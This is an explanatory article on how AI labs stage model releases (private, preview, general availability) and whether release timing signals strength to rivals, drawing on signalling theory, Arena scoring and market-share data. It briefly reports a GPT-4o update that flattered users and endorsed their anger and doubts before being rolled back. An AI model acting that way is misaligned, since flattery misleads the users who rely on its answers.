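# Staged and experimental AI model releases as signals between competing labs

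## Checkpoints, variants and the stages of a model release

In a staged release, a company publishes an AI model in steps, each of which opens the model to more people or commits the company to more support. Frontier labs, the companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable, release many of their models this way. A small group may test a new model for weeks before the lab releases it under a label such as "experimental" or "preview", and the finished product may follow months later or never. Labs also release models close together, sometimes within days or hours of a rival, and a lab may sell one model while keeping a stronger one for internal use. Whether rivals can learn anything from these releases, and how they affect public benchmarks and safety tests, depends first on how labs make models and open them to users.

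### One training run, many models

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little. The lab saves the weights at intervals so that it can recover from crashes and compare the model with earlier versions. Each saved set is a checkpoint, which the lab can run, test or train further. Outsiders seldom see checkpoints. Vendors of popular models do not release those from the later phases of training, so *BODHI* (2026), a study of how those phases change a model's reasoning, had to train most of its own. The fullest public record comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes every stage of its Olmo models. Olmo is much smaller than a frontier lab's flagship, so it is a better guide to the order of the work than to frontier budgets.

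Training has two parts. In the first, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, which produces the base model. In the second, post-training, the lab turns the base model into something people can use. It tunes the model on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days of base training for a 32-billion-parameter model (a parameter is one weight) and about 9 days of post-training. The team made three variants, meaning finished models that share a base: one reasons at length before it answers, one answers directly, and one is for research on reinforcement learning. For the first step of post-training alone, the team trained four candidates side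 by side for 36 hours, each with a different learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each step), then spent about 12 hours evaluating and merging them.

Olmo 3.1 shows how a new version can appear without a new model. Ai2 launched Olmo 3 on 20 November 2025, then continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, the chips used to train models. It announced the result as Olmo 3.1 on 12 December. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) and the technical report, the score rose from 72.5 to 78.1 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. It fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality. The extra run used about 4,700 GPU-days, about 12 percent of what the initial pretraining used.

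Frontier labs also work this way on products that millions of people use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch, each produced by new post-training. OpenAI's staff often test many small changes separately and then combine them into one candidate. After the fifth update, the model flattered users and endorsed their anger and doubts. OpenAI started that rollout on 24 April 2025 and finished it the next day. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

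Swapping one set of weights for another, or swapping back, therefore takes about a day. Post-training takes days or weeks, and testing takes as long as the lab allows. A lab that already has a tested variant can skip most of this work and release the variant within days of deciding to.

### The release stages

There is no common standard for the stages of a model release, and labs use the same words differently. Five stages are common enough to put in order: private, limited access, experimental, preview and general availability.

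At the private stage, only the lab and people it picks can use the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that it first put a candidate through automated tests of skill and behaviour, hands-on sessions with in-house experts, and safety evaluations, then gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. So some customers may already be using a model the lab has not announced. The lab has promised nothing and can drop the model without explanation. A held-back model, one that works inside the lab and is known or reported to be stronger than what the lab sells, is still at this stage.

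Limited access opens the model to outsiders whom the lab approves one by one. Google Cloud's description of "early access" comes closest to a general definition. Access is by invitation, may involve a confidentiality agreement, and carries no guarantee that the feature will ever be released. Labs also use this stage for models with dangerous skills. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* that Daybreak, its programme for approved cybersecurity defenders, now had two tiers. The first gives defenders general-purpose models for finding vulnerabilities. Giving defenders a model before everyone else is called sequenced access. The lab can end a tester's access at any time, subject to any agreement they have signed.

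"Experimental" is usually the first label under which any developer can try a model. Google, which has used the label more than other labs, describes experimental models as typically unsuitable for production, with tighter limits on the number of requests and no assurance that they will stay available. In an earlier version of its documentation, from the spring of 2025, Google also said that it could replace one experimental model with another without prior notice and did not guarantee that any of them would become stable. Three experimental Gemini models from late 2024 have the dates 14 November, 21 November and 6 December in their names. The third replaced the first two, and another experimental model replaced it in February 2025. By the summer of 2026, Google was releasing most of its early models as previews. Its list had more than a dozen previews and only one experimental model, a music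 generator.

A preview is a firmer offer, though how firm depends on the company. Google allows production use of its preview models, normally charges for them and promises at least two weeks' notice before retiring one. OpenAI gives two weeks as an example of how short the notice may be, and advises against using previews for critical work unless the customer can move quickly. Google Cloud's previews come with no support commitment and are meant for test environments. Anthropic uses "research preview" for early-stage product features, and warns in *Available beta and research preview features* that some of them never move past that stage.

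In practice, a lab can withdraw a preview model more abruptly than its documentation suggests. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro Preview in November 2025 as its state-of-the-art reasoning model. According to Google's developer changelog, the company announced on 26 February 2026 that the model would shut down on 9 March, eleven days later. From that day, requests for the old name went to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Thousands of developers could build on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but it never had a stable version.

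General availability means that anyone who pays can use the model and that the lab expects businesses to rely on it. The main benefit to customers is advance notice before a model is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal reasons require a faster exit. Its schedule gives GPT-5 exactly six months but GPT-4.1 only three. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days. Google says its stable models "usually don't change", but it made Gemini 3.7 Flash generally available on 13 August 2026 and announced eight weeks later, on 8 October, that requests for it would go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

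Some model names are aliases, which a lab can point to different weights over time. Google's "latest" names are aliases, and the model behind one can be stable, preview or experimental. In January 2026 Google switched its "pro-latest" alias to a preview model, which moved every developer using that name onto the preview. OpenAI has a similar alias, chat-latest, for the model then running in ChatGPT. OpenAI last changed the weights behind it on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and recommends a fixed model for production. Anthropic instead uses pinned names. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, it never changes the weights behind an existing model ID, and it gives an updated model a new ID. Behaviour can still shift a little, because Anthropic may alter the surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers that screen requests.

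### Benchmarks and the Arena score

Labs advertise a release with benchmark scores. A public benchmark, such as AIME, is a test that outsiders can use to compare models, usually a fixed set of questions with known answers and a published marking method. Arena, a public leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses visitors' votes instead of an answer key. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Votes cast by people who already know which model is which do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

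The Arena turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. The method assigns each model a rating and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale customary for such ratings, which comes from chess, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

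where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. The computer then searches for the set of ratings, for all models together, under which the votes that people actually cast would have been most probable. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they share. Only differences carry meaning: adding 50 points to every model would change no prediction.

Suppose model A has a rating of 1500 and model B has 1400. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Since 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, A should win about 64 of every 100 votes between them, and B about 36. With a lead of 30 points, the stronger model's expected win rate is 54 percent. With 10 points it is 51.4 percent, a difference from even odds that a user would hardly notice.

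The same calculation can estimate a model's lead from its votes. If A wins 640 of 1,000 direct votes, the best estimate of its lead is 100 points, but chance in the sample means the usual 95 percent range is about 78 to 123 points. Small gaps near the top of the table can easily be due to chance.

Labs can also test unreleased models on the Arena, which runs them under codenames. If the lab publishes a model and it meets the site's rules, its score goes on the leaderboard under its official name. In April 2025 LMArena, as the site was then called, counted more than 300 of these pre-release evaluations, and it had evaluated just over 400 models in all. The tests are useful product research for a lab, and they also let it try several variants and publish only the top scorer, a practice known as best-of-N selection.

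### Where staged release came from

The practice began as a safety measure. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish the full model because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released the smallest of four sizes immediately and the larger ones in May, August and November. Between releases it looked for signs of misuse and shared the model with outside researchers. When it released the largest, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, about a twentieth the size of the Olmo model above. The fears of 2019 now look out of proportion to what it could do, but labs have continued to release models in stages.

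Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, argued in 2023 that model releases fall on a gradient from closed to open. Her scale runs from fully closed systems through gradual release, hosted services, access through a programming interface and downloadable weights to full openness. Structured access, which Toby Shevlane proposed in 2022, covers the middle of that range. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an interface, where it can restrict what they do, watch for abuse and cut off their access.

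The main difference between GPT-2's staged release and today's is whether the lab can reverse a stage. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so each step was final and the only control was to wait before the next one. A frontier lab that hosts its own model can step back at any stage, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which makes early release less dangerous and commercially cheaper. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) use all three precedents to support their proposal for timing releases. They complain that the labs' safety frameworks, the published rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs, largely settle whether to deploy a model but leave open how to release it.

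In 2019, some researchers accused OpenAI of using the danger of GPT-2 as publicity, and the steps the company took are consistent with both that reading and its own. Today's release labels are similarly ambiguous. A lab may keep a model in preview to find dangerous behaviour while few people depend on it, to hear customers' complaints before fixing the design, or to get into the news the week a rival launches. Google wrote in its 2025 documentation that it released experimental models to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". The 2026 version omits only the last purpose. Neither version establishes why Google released any particular model when it did. To judge that, an outsider needs evidence about the release itself, such as whether the lab moved the date after a rival's announcement, which tests it had finished by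 then, and whether it changed the model in response to what users reported.

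## When a release counts as a signal to rivals

Economists call an act a signal when it changes what others believe about the sender because a weaker sender would find it harder or more expensive to do. This definition suits model releases better than the everyday one, which covers any pointed act, because it distinguishes between what a rival can learn from a launch and what the lab would like the rival to think.

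### Spence's condition

The definition comes from Spence (1973), who asked in *Job Market Signaling* how employers learn about applicants whose productivity they cannot observe before hiring them. Spence uses "indices" for observable attributes that applicants cannot change, such as age. He uses "signals" for those they can change at some cost in money, time or effort, such as education. Employers can learn about productivity from education only if education costs productive people less. If it cost everyone the same, applicants offered the same wages would all get the same amount of education, and employers could not tell them apart.

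Spence works this through with two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. An amount of education $y$ costs the less productive workers $y$ and the more productive ones $y/2$. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a threshold amount $y^*$, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody then has a reason to choose anything except zero or exactly $y^*$. The less productive workers stay out if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and the more productive ones get the education if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both hold when

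$$1 < y^* < 2$$

With a threshold of 1.5, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 on education to gain 1, so they skip it, while a more productive worker spends 0.75 to gain 1. The employer's guess is right at every hire, so the rule sustains itself, even though education in this example doesn't raise productivity. The rule can also leave everyone worse off. If the groups are equal in size, an employer who could not tell them apart would pay each worker 1.5. With the threshold at 1.5, the productive workers keep only 1.25 after paying for their education, and the others get 1.

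For a lab the same condition reads

$$c_{\text{strong}} < B < c_{\text{weak}}$$

where $B$ is what a lab gains if others take it for a strong one, and each $c$ is what the release costs a strong or a weak lab. If the gain exceeds both costs, every lab releases and nobody learns anything.

A release could reveal how many finished variants a lab has in reserve, how fast it can train and test another, and how cheaply it can run them. Outsiders cannot see these things for themselves, whereas they can usually judge the released model's quality by trying it. A lab with no tested variant in reserve would have to rush out something unfinished and let its users find the faults, so a release that is both quick and good is evidence that the lab has plenty of tested variants in reserve.

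An "experimental" label makes a release weaker evidence that a lab is strong, because the label reduces the risk to a weak lab and brings it closer to the risk a strong lab takes. General availability is stronger evidence, because the lab takes on business customers who will complain if the model performs poorly.

A release can be a signal even if the lab didn't intend it as one. Spence says explicitly that job applicants need not think of themselves as signalling, and a student can get a degree for its own sake and still inform employers. Similarly, a lab that keeps to a schedule it fixed months ago can reveal its strength to rivals it never considered. But a lab that picks its date purely to upstage a competitor may reveal nothing if any lab could have done the same. Showing that a release informed a rival therefore requires different evidence from showing that a rival's launch caused it.

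### Cheap talk, preannouncements and coincidence

Spence designed his signaling model for senders who are numerous and rarely in the market, whereas frontier labs are few and release several models a year. He noted that prominent senders who return to the market repeatedly can also gain credibility through a reputation for accuracy. That reputation matters for labs' statements rather than for the models they release.

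Cheap talk is a message that costs nothing to send and commits the sender to nothing. Posts that call a new model the best in the world, or hint that a much better one is coming, are cheap talk. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) treats announcements of unfinished products as cheap talk and shows that they can still convey some information about quality when the firm has a reputation to protect. *Vaporware as a Means of Entry Deterrence* (Haan, 2003) models a firm that alone knows whether it can bring a new version to market. Falsely announcing one to keep a competitor out can be an equilibrium strategy, and the possibility of such bluffs can hurt consumers even when the product is real.

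Outsiders had good reason to doubt the release dates that software companies announced. Bayus, Jain and Rao reported in 2001 that 47 percent of 123 key software products announced before their introduction between 1985 and 1995 came out more than three months late. Not all of those firms were bluffing, since software is often late for honest reasons, but customers who believed the announced dates were still wrong about half the time.

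A preannouncement can also influence buyers without a bluff or hidden quality. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, studied products that become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. Early adopters of a new standard are hurt most by incompatibility, so a market can stay with an old product too long. Announcing that a better product is coming persuades some buyers to wait, and the old product's user base stops growing. These buyers change their plans because they have learned a date, and they need not have learned anything about how capable the seller is.

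An experimental release differs from an announcement in that people can use the model. Labs often combine the two. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it also said that two smaller models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, would follow "over the coming weeks" (Forlini and Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). Customers could test Opus 5.5 that afternoon but had to take Anthropic's word about the other two.

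Two labs may release models in the same week by coincidence, for example because both wanted to finish before a holiday or because a new generation of chips reached both at about the same time. Each lab could still learn from the other's launch, but neither launch would be a response to the other.

### The audiences for a release

Rivals are the best-informed audience because they can run the new model within minutes of its release and know from their own work how long post-training and testing take. A quick update that impresses the public may seem routine to a competitor. This is consistent with Spence's signaling theory, in which the same attribute can be a signal for one kind of job but not for another, depending on whether more and less capable workers face different costs in acquiring it.

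Customers look at the model more than at what its timing implies about the lab, and some act quickly. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found that a new frontier model on the marketplace OpenRouter took a median of one week to enter an application's ten most-used models. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, by changing one line of text, so large companies with negotiated contracts probably move more slowly. Labs that could lose revenue this way have a reason to respond quickly to a rival's release, whatever the response reveals.

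Investors notice releases too. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examined share prices around 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Shares most exposed to AI outperformed those least exposed in the few days around the launches. Because this result covers AI-exposed shares as a group, it is evidence that launches change investors' view of the technology, but it gives little indication of whether they think better of the particular lab.

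In theory, releases matter most as signals to recruits. A researcher choosing an employer cannot inspect its unreleased models or internal tools, so a steady run of good releases is one of the few visible hints of what working there would be like. But salaries, computing budgets and friends at the lab are hints too, and it would be hard to show that a launch date changed anyone's mind.

### Google and OpenAI, November and December 2024

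In late 2024, Google and OpenAI traded first place on the Arena, starting with Google's Gemini-Exp-1114. According to Neowin's *Google's latest experimental Gemini model beats OpenAI's GPT-4o model*, it scored 1344 based on more than 6,000 votes over the preceding week, compared with 1301 for Google's previous model. It tied with OpenAI's September version of ChatGPT-4o and won half of their direct contests.

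OpenAI's next version of ChatGPT-4o, dated 20 November, took the lead on 21 November. Google released Gemini-Exp-1121 the same day, and it was soon in first place (Willison, 2024, *Say hello to gemini-exp-1121*). On 6 December Google released Gemini-Exp-1206, which also took first place. Neowin's *Google's new Gemini model now holds the No. 1 spot* (2024) reports that Gemini-Exp-1206 overtook ChatGPT-4o and does not mention Gemini-Exp-1121, so OpenAI may have regained the lead in between.

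Google cannot have built Gemini-Exp-1121 in response to OpenAI's model, which had led the Arena for less than a day. At most, Google could have changed the release date of a model it had already finished. OpenAI could therefore learn that Google had another competitive variant ready a week after the last one, and then another about two weeks later. A lab with only one good candidate could not have kept this up, so the sequence comes close to meeting Spence's condition. OpenAI could learn less about how far ahead Google was, because experimental models are easy to release and the Arena scores had problems.

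There is little direct evidence that the labs intended these releases as signals to each other. Neither Willison nor Neowin reports that either lab linked its release dates to the other's, although Neowin describes the whole episode as a contest. The 6 December release also has a public explanation unrelated to OpenAI, as Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, introduced the model by noting that it was the first anniversary of the original Gemini release. Meta released Llama 3.3 the same day. Google later said that experimental releases highlight its pace of innovation, which suggests that it wanted to be seen moving fast but does not explain why it chose 21 November.

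### From Grok 4.1 to GPT-5.2, November and December 2025

Four competing labs released models within eight days in November 2025. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

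The first three releases came too close together for any of them to have been built in response to another. xAI said it had been quietly running early builds of Grok 4.1 for some users since the start of November. It could have chosen 17 November to get ahead of Gemini 3, which much of the industry was expecting, but it could also have launched two weeks into the trial without reacting to a rival.

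Of the four cases, GPT-5.2 has the most direct evidence. In early December, several news outlets reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. The memo put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, including advertising, because Google was gaining ground. The Verge then reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2, which had been planned for later in the month. When the model came out, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped by concentrating resources but was not the reason for launching that week.

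The memo is good evidence that a rival's success changed OpenAI's priorities. An unnamed source and a named executive disagree about the launch date, and the executive had an obvious interest in making the release look unhurried. Even if The Verge was right, the date moved by only a week or two, so the model may already have been nearly finished. Google learned from GPT-5.2 that OpenAI could release an improved flagship model within about three weeks of falling behind, and it would have learned much the same if the date had not moved.

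### Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within half an hour of each other. Neither release could have been a reply to the other in the ordinary sense, because half an hour is too short to evaluate a rival's model, decide to respond and launch a product.

TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic moved its launch 15 minutes earlier. If so, both had chosen that day before either model was released. They may have chosen it independently, or one may have heard of the other's plan, since journalists and large customers often know launch dates in advance. The companies were competing for headlines, and Anthropic's change looks like a reaction. But a weak lab can publish a web page 15 minutes early as easily as a strong one, so a rival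 could learn nothing about Anthropic's models from the change.

The models themselves were more informative. Each lab learned on the same day that the other had a strong new coding model ready, and each would have learned this a week later if the launches had been a week apart.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, 22 September 2026

On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper than its flagship GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Press accounts disagree about who went first. Lü (吕, 2026) reported in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Anthropic followed OpenAI by about an hour and a half (*最高降50%，OpenAI、Anthropic同日降价推新模型*). Riley's (2026) headline, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI counters*, gives the opposite order. Forlini and Nolan wrote only that the releases came within hours of each other, which they took as a sign of heated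 rivalry.

Lü's account is more specific because it gives the interval between the releases, and if it is correct, "counters" must be wrong. Whichever release came first, 90 minutes is far too short to prepare a model, its price list and its safety tests. Anthropic said that outside groups had evaluated Opus 5.5 and that its alignment testing was the company's most rigorous so far. OpenAI had launched Astra earlier that month and often follows a flagship with cheaper versions. None of the three reports quotes either company on why it chose that day.

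The prices are a better candidate for a signal than the timing. OpenAI set its prices 50 percent below its promotional rate for GPT-5.6, the previous generation, and called the cut permanent. Anthropic cut its basic prices by 20 percent and said Opus 5.5 cost 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Both labs attributed the cuts to more efficient operation. A lasting price cut is more expensive for a lab with high running costs than for one with low running costs, as Spence's condition requires.

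Low prices are still an ambiguous signal, because a lab with plenty of investors' money can also sell below cost for a long time. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Forlini and Nolan that the price war was eroding both labs' ability to profit. A rival could infer from OpenAI's new prices that the lab has low costs or that it has a high tolerance for losses, and the two call for different responses.

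These were also the first models either company had released since both publicly called for a coordinated slowdown at the frontier. Neither was a large step up in capability, so the launches did not clearly contradict those calls. They could not demonstrate restraint either, because a lab with no intention of slowing down would also release cheaper models.

### A base-rate test

Four cases chosen because they look like direct contests cannot establish that labs time their releases against each other, since people forget the launches that didn't coincide. A fairer check would start from a full list of releases and estimate how often they would fall close together by chance.

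Zhang and colleagues call a model version frontier if its capability on arrival is in the top tenth of everything then on sale. They counted 30 such versions on OpenRouter over 116 weeks, from early 2024 to the spring of 2026. Eight were Anthropic's, and the median one of these came a week after a rival's frontier release.

They did not compare that week with chance. The calculation below does, and it is separate from their results. It treats the other 22 releases as falling at random over the 116 weeks, at an average rate of $22/116 \approx 0.19$ a week. The chance that at least one of them falls in the $t$ weeks before a given Anthropic release is then

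$$P(\text{wait} \le t) = 1 - e^{-0.19t}$$

The median wait is the value of $t$ that sets this equal to one half, about 3.7 weeks. Anthropic's actual median of one week is much shorter. For $t = 1$ the formula gives 17 percent, so we would expect about one or two of the eight releases to come within a week of a rival's. If the eight releases are independent, the chance that at least four would come that soon is about 3.5 percent.

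Taken alone, that is moderate evidence that Anthropic's releases tend to follow its rivals', but small changes to the assumptions quickly weaken it. The data are weekly, so a recorded gap of one week can really be a few days or nearly two weeks. Launches may also cluster for reasons common to every lab. The table shows how the evidence changes if a "one-week" gap covers longer waits, and if all labs, including Anthropic, release only during busy seasons that make up half the calendar.

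| When labs release | Longest wait counted | Chance for one release | Chance for at least 4 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any week, at random | 1 week | 17% | 3.5% |
| Any week, at random | 1.5 weeks | 25% | 11% |
| Any week, at random | 2 weeks | 32% | 22% |
| Busy seasons only | 1 week | 32% | 22% |
| Busy seasons only | 1.5 weeks | 43% | 49% |

In the last row, the result has about a 50 percent chance of occurring even though no lab reacts to any other. The busy seasons are an invented example, but real launches do cluster. Zhang and colleagues studied a broader group, the top quarter by capability, and found an average of 0.54 new versions a week. If these had been spread at random, about 42 percent of weeks would have had at least one release, but only 24 percent did. Some of the clustering comes from single labs that release two or three versions on one day, and the published figures do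 not separate that from several labs choosing the same week.

Eight releases is also a very small sample. If two of them came out together, as members of one model family often do, a single coincidence is counted twice. Moving one release by ten days could shift the median noticeably. The test also measures gaps only backwards from Anthropic's release dates. A short gap could mean that Anthropic hurried to answer a rival, or that the rival hurried to launch before an Anthropic model it knew was coming.

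We can use the same counts to estimate how likely the February 2026 collision was by chance. The 116 weeks contain 580 weekdays. If 8 releases from Anthropic and 22 from rivals fell on them at random, the expected number of same-day pairs would be $8 \times 22 / 580$, or about 0.3, and the chance of at least one would be about 26 percent. The true chance is higher because labs avoid some weekdays and most holidays, so one shared launch day in two years is unremarkable.

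Zhang and colleagues' model of the race also fits poorly with same-day launches. In the model, two labs decide each month whether to pay for a release or let their current model age. In every stable pattern the model settles into, the labs release in different months. When releases are cheap, each lab follows the other by one or two months, and when they are expensive, by five or six. The model leaves out publicity, and its monthly steps cannot represent a reply within days. But a lab that cared only about having the better product on sale would apparently leave more time between launches than labs did in 2025 and 2026.

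Exact launch days for all 30 versions would allow a stronger test. A researcher could shuffle Anthropic's dates within each month many times, which preserves the busy seasons, and count how often the shuffled gaps are as short as the real ones. Repeating the test for OpenAI and Google would show whether they also tend to release soon after their rivals.

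## Why labs answer a rival's release quickly

A lab with an ageing model starts to lose customers within weeks of a rival's launch, whatever the rival meant by it. The best measurements of this come from Zhang and colleagues, whose release counts are used in the base-rate test above. They mainly studied how fast a trained model loses its commercial value. A model from 2024 answers a question today exactly as it did at launch, so any value it has lost must be due to the newer models on sale beside it.

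### How fast a model loses customers

OpenRouter resells access to models from almost every large developer, at the developer's posted price plus a small fee. It publishes how many tokens each model processes. A token is a word or part of a word, and labs bill by the million tokens. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly token counts from 437 archived copies of the site and, for the latest 22 weeks, OpenRouter's own data feed. They matched these counts to prices and benchmark scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version's revenue is its token count multiplied by its price, and its revenue share is that revenue divided by the revenue of all paid models.

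Benchmarks change too often to compare a model from 2024 directly with one from 2026. The study therefore uses the kind of method examiners use to compare students who took different tests, estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability from all the scores together. On the resulting scale, GPT-4o from May 2024 is zero and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the models on sale differ. The best model on the market improves by about one unit a year.

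The study follows each version from its fourth week, when the launch rush is over. Twelve weeks later, the median frontier version had lost half its revenue share. It had lost three quarters after 20 weeks and 96 percent after a year. The pace varies by type of work. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic OpenRouter classifies, a frontier version's share halves in nine weeks. In role-play, halving takes about seven months, and in translation the study found no decline during the first year.

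A model can lose market share without losing much income. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale after that year earned only 8 percent less than at the start. An ageing model's loss on OpenRouter is therefore mostly forgone growth. The market as a whole grew more slowly. If OpenRouter's revenue had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, the same loss of share would have cut the version's income by 67 to 78 percent.

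A model version also earns most of its revenue early. Developers announce a version's retirement after a median of 11 months, and by then it has earned 88 percent of its total revenue on the platform. This gives a lab with a tested variant in reserve a reason to release it soon. The variant's advantage shrinks as rivals improve, and each month of waiting shortens the time in which it can sell well.

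The data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) lists what ties these customers to a supplier: saved conversations, coding tools that staff have spent weeks configuring, and contracts that settle who is liable for the data. The rival also needs enough servers to serve new customers. Moonshot, a Chinese lab, had to pause new subscriptions soon after launching its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity.

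Still, switching is common outside OpenRouter. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52 percent of the businesses that paid OpenAI or Anthropic paid both, and 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. A company that already pays both labs can move work between them without signing a new contract. Users of the labs' own chat apps probably change models at least as fast as OpenRouter users do, because a lab usually moves all its users to a new model on launch day, but they remain that lab's customers.

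### Who takes the lost share

A version can lose share to its developer's next model or to a rival's. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues tracked which versions gained share each week. They needed a fixed baseline because a strong new model lowers every other version's share at once. They used versions at least 26 weeks old whose prices had not changed, and assumed that these versions stayed equally attractive. Under that assumption, a drop in the group's combined share means that the alternatives improved.

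For the 28 frontier versions still on sale a year after launch, rivals' newer versions accounted for 84 percent of the average loss and the developer's own newer versions for 14 percent. Price changes explained almost none of it. A second calculation allows for loyalty, so that a Claude user is more likely to move to the next Claude than to a competitor. In that calculation, the developer's own newer versions account for about a third of the loss and rivals' for 79 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent because a gain in the old version's own appeal offset part of the loss.

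The four-fifths estimate is fairly uncertain. With only 28 versions, the 95 percent range for the rivals' part runs from 63 percent to more than 100 percent of the loss. If the fixed group consists of versions at least a year old, the estimate drops to 53 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the study's most dramatic case, also shows how much a lab can hurt its own product. It earned more than 80 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's launch, although comparable rival models came out in the same weeks.

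The study's main weakness as evidence about quick replies is that releases overlap. Each of the four flagship models it examines closely faced between 48 and 74 rival releases of similar or greater capability during its life, more than one every two weeks. A version's share fell by about 23 percent on average in the four weeks after such a release, and by about 21 percent in the rare four-week periods without one. Versions also did not lose more when the new rival was more capable. The study is therefore good evidence that a lab cannot go long without releasing something, but it cannot show that answering a particular launch within days wins anything back.

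### What a lead is worth

Zhang and colleagues use a standard model of consumer choice to estimate how much better an AI model must be to win customers. Each buyer picks the version with the greatest appeal, which depends on capability, price, speed and how well it suits the buyer's task. If everything but capability is equal, a version's share is proportional to $e^{\theta k}$, where $k$ is its capability and $\theta$ measures how much buyers care about capability. They estimate $\theta$ at 2.74, so one extra unit of capability multiplies a version's share relative to a rival's by about 15.

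Suppose a lab with share $s$ moves ahead by $\Delta$ while everyone else stands still. Its new share is

$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{\theta\Delta}}{1 - s + s\,e^{\theta\Delta}}$$

The study assumes three equal labs that each hold 0.27 of the market, with the remaining 0.19 going to free tiers and small models. If one lab gains a lead of 0.3 units, about three and a half months of frontier progress, the multiplier is $e^{2.74 \times 0.3}$, or about 2.28, which raises 0.27 to 0.61. The lab's new share is 0.61/(0.73 + 0.61), or 0.46. If it falls behind by 0.3 units instead, the multiplier is 0.44 and its share drops to 0.12/(0.73 + 0.12), or 0.14.

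The lead adds 19 percentage points of share and the lag subtracts 13. A lab that spent half its time ahead and half behind would therefore average a share of about 0.30, more than the 0.27 it would get by staying level. The second derivative of share with respect to capability, $\theta^2 s(1-s)(1-2s)$, is positive whenever the share is below one half, so each further step ahead in that range adds more share than the one before.

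By the same arithmetic, a lab that has slipped to 0.14 regains 13 points by catching up. If it then goes 0.3 units ahead, it gains 32 points in total, more than twice as much for twice the progress. The lab therefore does better to jump past its rival or save its money for now than to release a model that only draws level. When Zhang and colleagues simulated labs that could adjust their investment continuously, a lab 0.3 units behind invested almost nothing, while one 0.3 units ahead kept pace with the frontier. They found no stable outcome in which equal labs stay level. They call the race a preemption game, a contest in which each side wants to take the lead before the other does.

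The formula gives the eventual market shares, but customers need time to test a new model and adapt their software. By the study's estimate, about 12 percent of the remaining adjustment happens each week. At that rate, the lab above, whose share is falling from 0.27 to 0.14, would have 0.25 after one week, 0.21 after four and 0.16 after twelve. Replying within a month therefore saves a good deal of revenue. Replying on the same day instead of the next saves only about a third of a percentage point of market share for one day, so lost sales can explain why labs reply within weeks much better than why they reply within hours. The largest coding agents may be an exception, since they buy so much that switching pays for itself quickly.

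### The release game

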